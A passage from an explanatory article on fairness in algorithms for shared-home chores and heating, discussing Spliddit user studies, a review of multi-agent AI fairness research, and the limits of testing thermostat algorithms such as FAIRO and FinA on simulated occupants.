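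Lee and Baykal's study is closer to the situation in a shared home, because its participants divided rent and chores. On average, they rated Spliddit's decisions somewhat fair, about 5 out of 7. But 30 percent rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36 percent rated the group's result that low, even though Spliddit's algorithms have mathematical guarantees of fairness.

Many complaints were about which kind of fairness the website used. Its algorithms try to give people what they value, but about two thirds of the participants thought it essential for everyone to get similar amounts. One who had done well said, "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair." When dividing goods, the website also gave everyone the same 1,000 points to spread over the items, which is a form of rescaling. Some participants objected that they didn't care as much as others did. They would have given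 way to someone with a good reason, but the website didn't allow for this.

In a second experiment, 103 people in 33 groups divided chores in a laboratory kitchen and then did them. About half of the groups used Spliddit, and the rest talked it over for up to ten minutes. People thought the divisions they had discussed were fairer than Spliddit's, though this depended on how influential they were in groups and how much they knew about programming. Lee and Baykal think that taking part in the discussion made people feel responsible for the result and let each group decide what fairness meant.

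Letting an algorithm decide can have advantages over discussion. In the first experiment, 14 of the 55 participants valued Spliddit as a go-between in awkward situations, and nine thought it fairer because it was objective. A quiet tenant may prefer a thermostat with fixed rules to a weekly argument with two confident housemates. As a compromise, the occupants could discuss the rule once and let the system apply it, but neither experiment tested that.

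It is also unclear outside heating whom fairness is for. *Where are the Humans?* (Allmendinger, Deck and Mueller, 2026) reviews 23 studies of fairness in systems of several AI agents. It finds that researchers often treat fairness superficially and without a solid ethical basis. It calls for human oversight and for a precise statement of what fairness is meant to achieve and who should benefit.

### What simulated occupants leave unknown

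FaiR-IoT, FAIRO and FinA were all tested in houses with simulated occupants. Elmalaki chose simulation because of the pandemic and to keep people safe. The results show how the algorithms behave if the assumptions about people are correct, but not whether real occupants would be more comfortable or feel more fairly treated.

Comparing people is much easier in the FAIRO and FinA houses because the occupants are assumed to differ only in their schedules. Everyone wants 62 degrees when asleep and 77 when relaxing, with the same tolerance. Elmalaki assumed that age, sex and time of day did not matter in her model of the occupants, but the comfort votes behind OccuReward suggest that elderly women and young men can want quite different temperatures.

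Judging satisfaction by the thermostat setting can also hide discomfort. In the FAIRO and FinA houses, the thermostat let the room drift by 2.5 degrees Celsius (4.5 degrees Fahrenheit) either side of the setting. A setting 2.5 degrees Fahrenheit from someone's preference counts as satisfactory, so a person could be 7 degrees Fahrenheit too cold and still count as satisfied.

Simulated occupants don't put on a jumper, open a window, exaggerate, resent a housemate or come to trust the system. This matters particularly for FinA, because Zhao and Elmalaki justify it partly by arguing that people cooperate more with systems they see as equitable. Their simulation can't test that claim, because its occupants could not cooperate less, however the system treated them.

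A modest trial could answer some of these questions. Each household would live with round robin and FAIRO for a few weeks each, in random order. The researchers would ask each occupant privately how comfortable they were and how fair the system seemed, and would count how often anyone overrode it. In the simulation, FAIRO made the occupants' satisfaction more equal but satisfied all three less often. Letting the households choose which system to keep at the end would show whether real people think that is a good trade.
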